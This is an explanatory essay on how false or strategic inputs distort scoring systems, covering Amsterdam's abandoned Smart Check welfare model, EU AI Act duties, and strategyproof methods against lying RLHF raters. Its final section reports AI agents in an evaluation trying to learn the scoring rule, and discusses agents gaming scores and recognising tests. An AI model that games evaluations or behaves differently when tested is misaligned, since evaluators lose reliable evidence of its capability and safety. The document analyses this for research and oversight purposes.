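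The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The labels came from 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people whom officials had chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An applicant who had fooled the investigators would have been labelled honest in the training data.

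The mix of cases was also unrealistic. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. In the training data, a score of 0.56 meant odds of about 1.27 to 1 that an application deserved investigation. If 7 per cent of ordinary applications deserve it, the odds for the same score are about 13 times lower, or a chance of roughly 9 per cent. The threshold would have had to be about 0.94 to correspond to a 56 per cent chance in practice. This rough calculation assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities and that the caseworkers' 7 per cent is the true rate, and neither is certain.

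Amsterdam took more precautions than most agencies. It consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and tested both the model and its caseworkers for bias. The first version, which the city ran in 2022 without consequences for applicants, was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then gave some training cases more weight and others less, and most of this difference disappeared.

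According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city also divided the work on flagged applications among three members of staff. One checked whether an application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city trained them and wrote instructions to prevent automation bias. The investigator was best placed to find new facts, because investigators could request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. But investigators were most likely to see the applications that the model flagged.

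In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

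With so few applications, some of that reversal could be chance. If, for example, the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would mean about 98 of 800. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the underlying rates were equal.

Project staff wanted another year of testing, but they could not rule out that the model discriminated. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city then went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

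Nobody measured whether distrust or gaming affected Smart Check's data. Lighthouse Reports found the worse performance "difficult to attribute" and suggested that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias. The distrust on record is the political opposition of the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that objected to the model from the start and asked the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment. Its opposition doesn't show that applicants withheld facts or stayed away.

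Applicants could have falsified some features, since the city took information on income and assets from its application system. But they had only a few months to learn the rule, and the public register listed the kinds of data but not their weights.

Dishonest answers could have distorted the city's fairness test without anybody noticing. The city counted people as wrongly flagged if a closer look found that their applications did not warrant investigation. If one group hid income more successfully than another, more of its members would have looked wrongly flagged, and correcting for that apparent bias would have favoured the group that was better at hiding income. There is no evidence that this happened, but the city's test could not have ruled it out.

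Lighthouse Reports had limited access as an overseer because data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records. Its journalists designed tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received only totals. They saw no sign that the city had altered the figures, but acknowledged that they had to trust it. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. This kind of remote access can expose bias in recorded decisions, but it can't show whether the applicants' answers were true.

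### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. In an example that closely matches Smart Check, the European Commission's *Essential Services* classes software that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk, even if a human case handler then takes over. The high-risk list also covers risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, and four uses in migration, asylum and border control, according to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

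The table summarises the duties most relevant to false data. The first three come from the text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* and the last from the European Commission's *Article 72*.

| Duty | Main requirement | Limit where inputs may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality (Article 10) | Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Covers the data used to build and test a model, not a new applicant's answers |
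| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output | Does not require evidence from outside the file |
| Feedback loops (Article 15) | Systems that keep learning in use must limit the effect of biased outputs on later inputs | Does not mention people who change their answers because of the system |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Does not require random checks of recorded outcomes |

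None of these articles mentions false answers by the people a system scores, but some general wording could cover them. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data measure and identify gaps in the data. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from "interaction with natural persons". A regulator could argue that a provider who ignores well-known incentives to lie has failed these duties, though the Act doesn't say so.

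The cybersecurity rules fit less well. They deal with "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses, for example by planting false training data. Claimants who fill in their own forms and doctors who enter diagnoses are authorised to do so.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to make sure that its input data are relevant and representative, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data". A welfare office controls which questions it asks, but not whether people answer truthfully. The office must also tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. This is fair to them, but it could change their answers, as some participants in Nairobi changed their phone use after learning only what the app was predicting.

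Oversight may be weakest in immigration enforcement, where fear has had some of its clearest effects. The monitoring duty does not cover law-enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data, so providers of policing or deportation tools may learn less about their tools' errors.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main requirements for systems like Smart Check from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance could recommend checking a random sample of cases, although the Act does not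 require it.

### Raters with something to gain

AI developers also depend on what people report. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, and the developer trains the system to produce the kind they prefer. The comparisons act as labels, so a rater who answers falsely changes what the system learns. An auditor can check a claimant's income against a bank statement, but has no similar record to check a rater's preferences against.

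*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the finished system to suit themselves. It models each rater's satisfaction with an output as a weighted sum of the output's measurable features. The developer estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons of outputs, then looks for the behaviour with the highest average satisfaction.

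One of their examples needs only two raters and two possible responses, a and b. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about politeness (labels added here for illustration).

| | Brevity | Politeness | Total if both are honest | Total if rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Response b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer chooses a. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, their reported satisfaction with a falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the developer chooses b instead. Rater 1's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly.

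A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever do better by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters.

The proof treats the raters as voters. A classic theorem about voting shows that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater fails when the others want the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options fails when nobody likes either. These are worst cases, and a strategyproof method could do much better when raters mostly agree.

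One method gets better results by allowing raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates the weight each rater gives to each feature, then uses the median weight for that feature. Suppose three raters give politeness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the third exaggerates to 5, the average jumps from 0.53 to 1.9, but the median stays at 0.5. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

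The upper limit on what a rater can gain by lying halves when raters make four times as many comparisons. The system approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons both grow. But part of the bound on the error grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to hold that part steady.

The guarantee requires that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. The two-response example breaks this condition because more brevity always means less politeness. The main results are theorems about raters whose preferences fit a simple formula, and Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the method on real raters.

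Taking the median can also discard honest answers. If two of five raters badly need a feature and three don't care about it, its median weight is zero. The median also doesn't help when most raters have the same motive to lie. Like the flat cut in Medicare payments, it works well only against some patterns of exaggeration.

### When an AI system is the scored party

Developers and outside evaluators also score AI systems to decide whether they are capable and safe enough to use. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent that knows the scoring rule may be able to game it, as people in Nairobi did. More tests of the same kind would then have the same flaw, as held-out records from the same clinic do.

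The comparison between claimants and AI systems fails for distrust. A welfare claimant may fear losing a home, a child or the right to stay in a country. AI systems do not have those reasons for fear, so the evidence on chilling effects is no basis for predicting how they will behave. They also cannot avoid assessment, because the evaluator decides when to run them. An AI system may still give misleading results, but the explanation has to be how its developers trained it and what the test rewards.

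An evaluator can also start two identical copies of an AI system on the same task, show the scoring rule to only one, and repeat this hundreds of times. A welfare agency cannot do this with a family, and the researchers in Nairobi could not make participants forget a formula they had seen.

Reruns help less if the system can recognise a test, because every repetition then measures how it behaves when tested. Copies of the same system are also likely to respond to the same trick, so one successful way to game the score could spread across thousands of uses, as one did through officials in Colombia.
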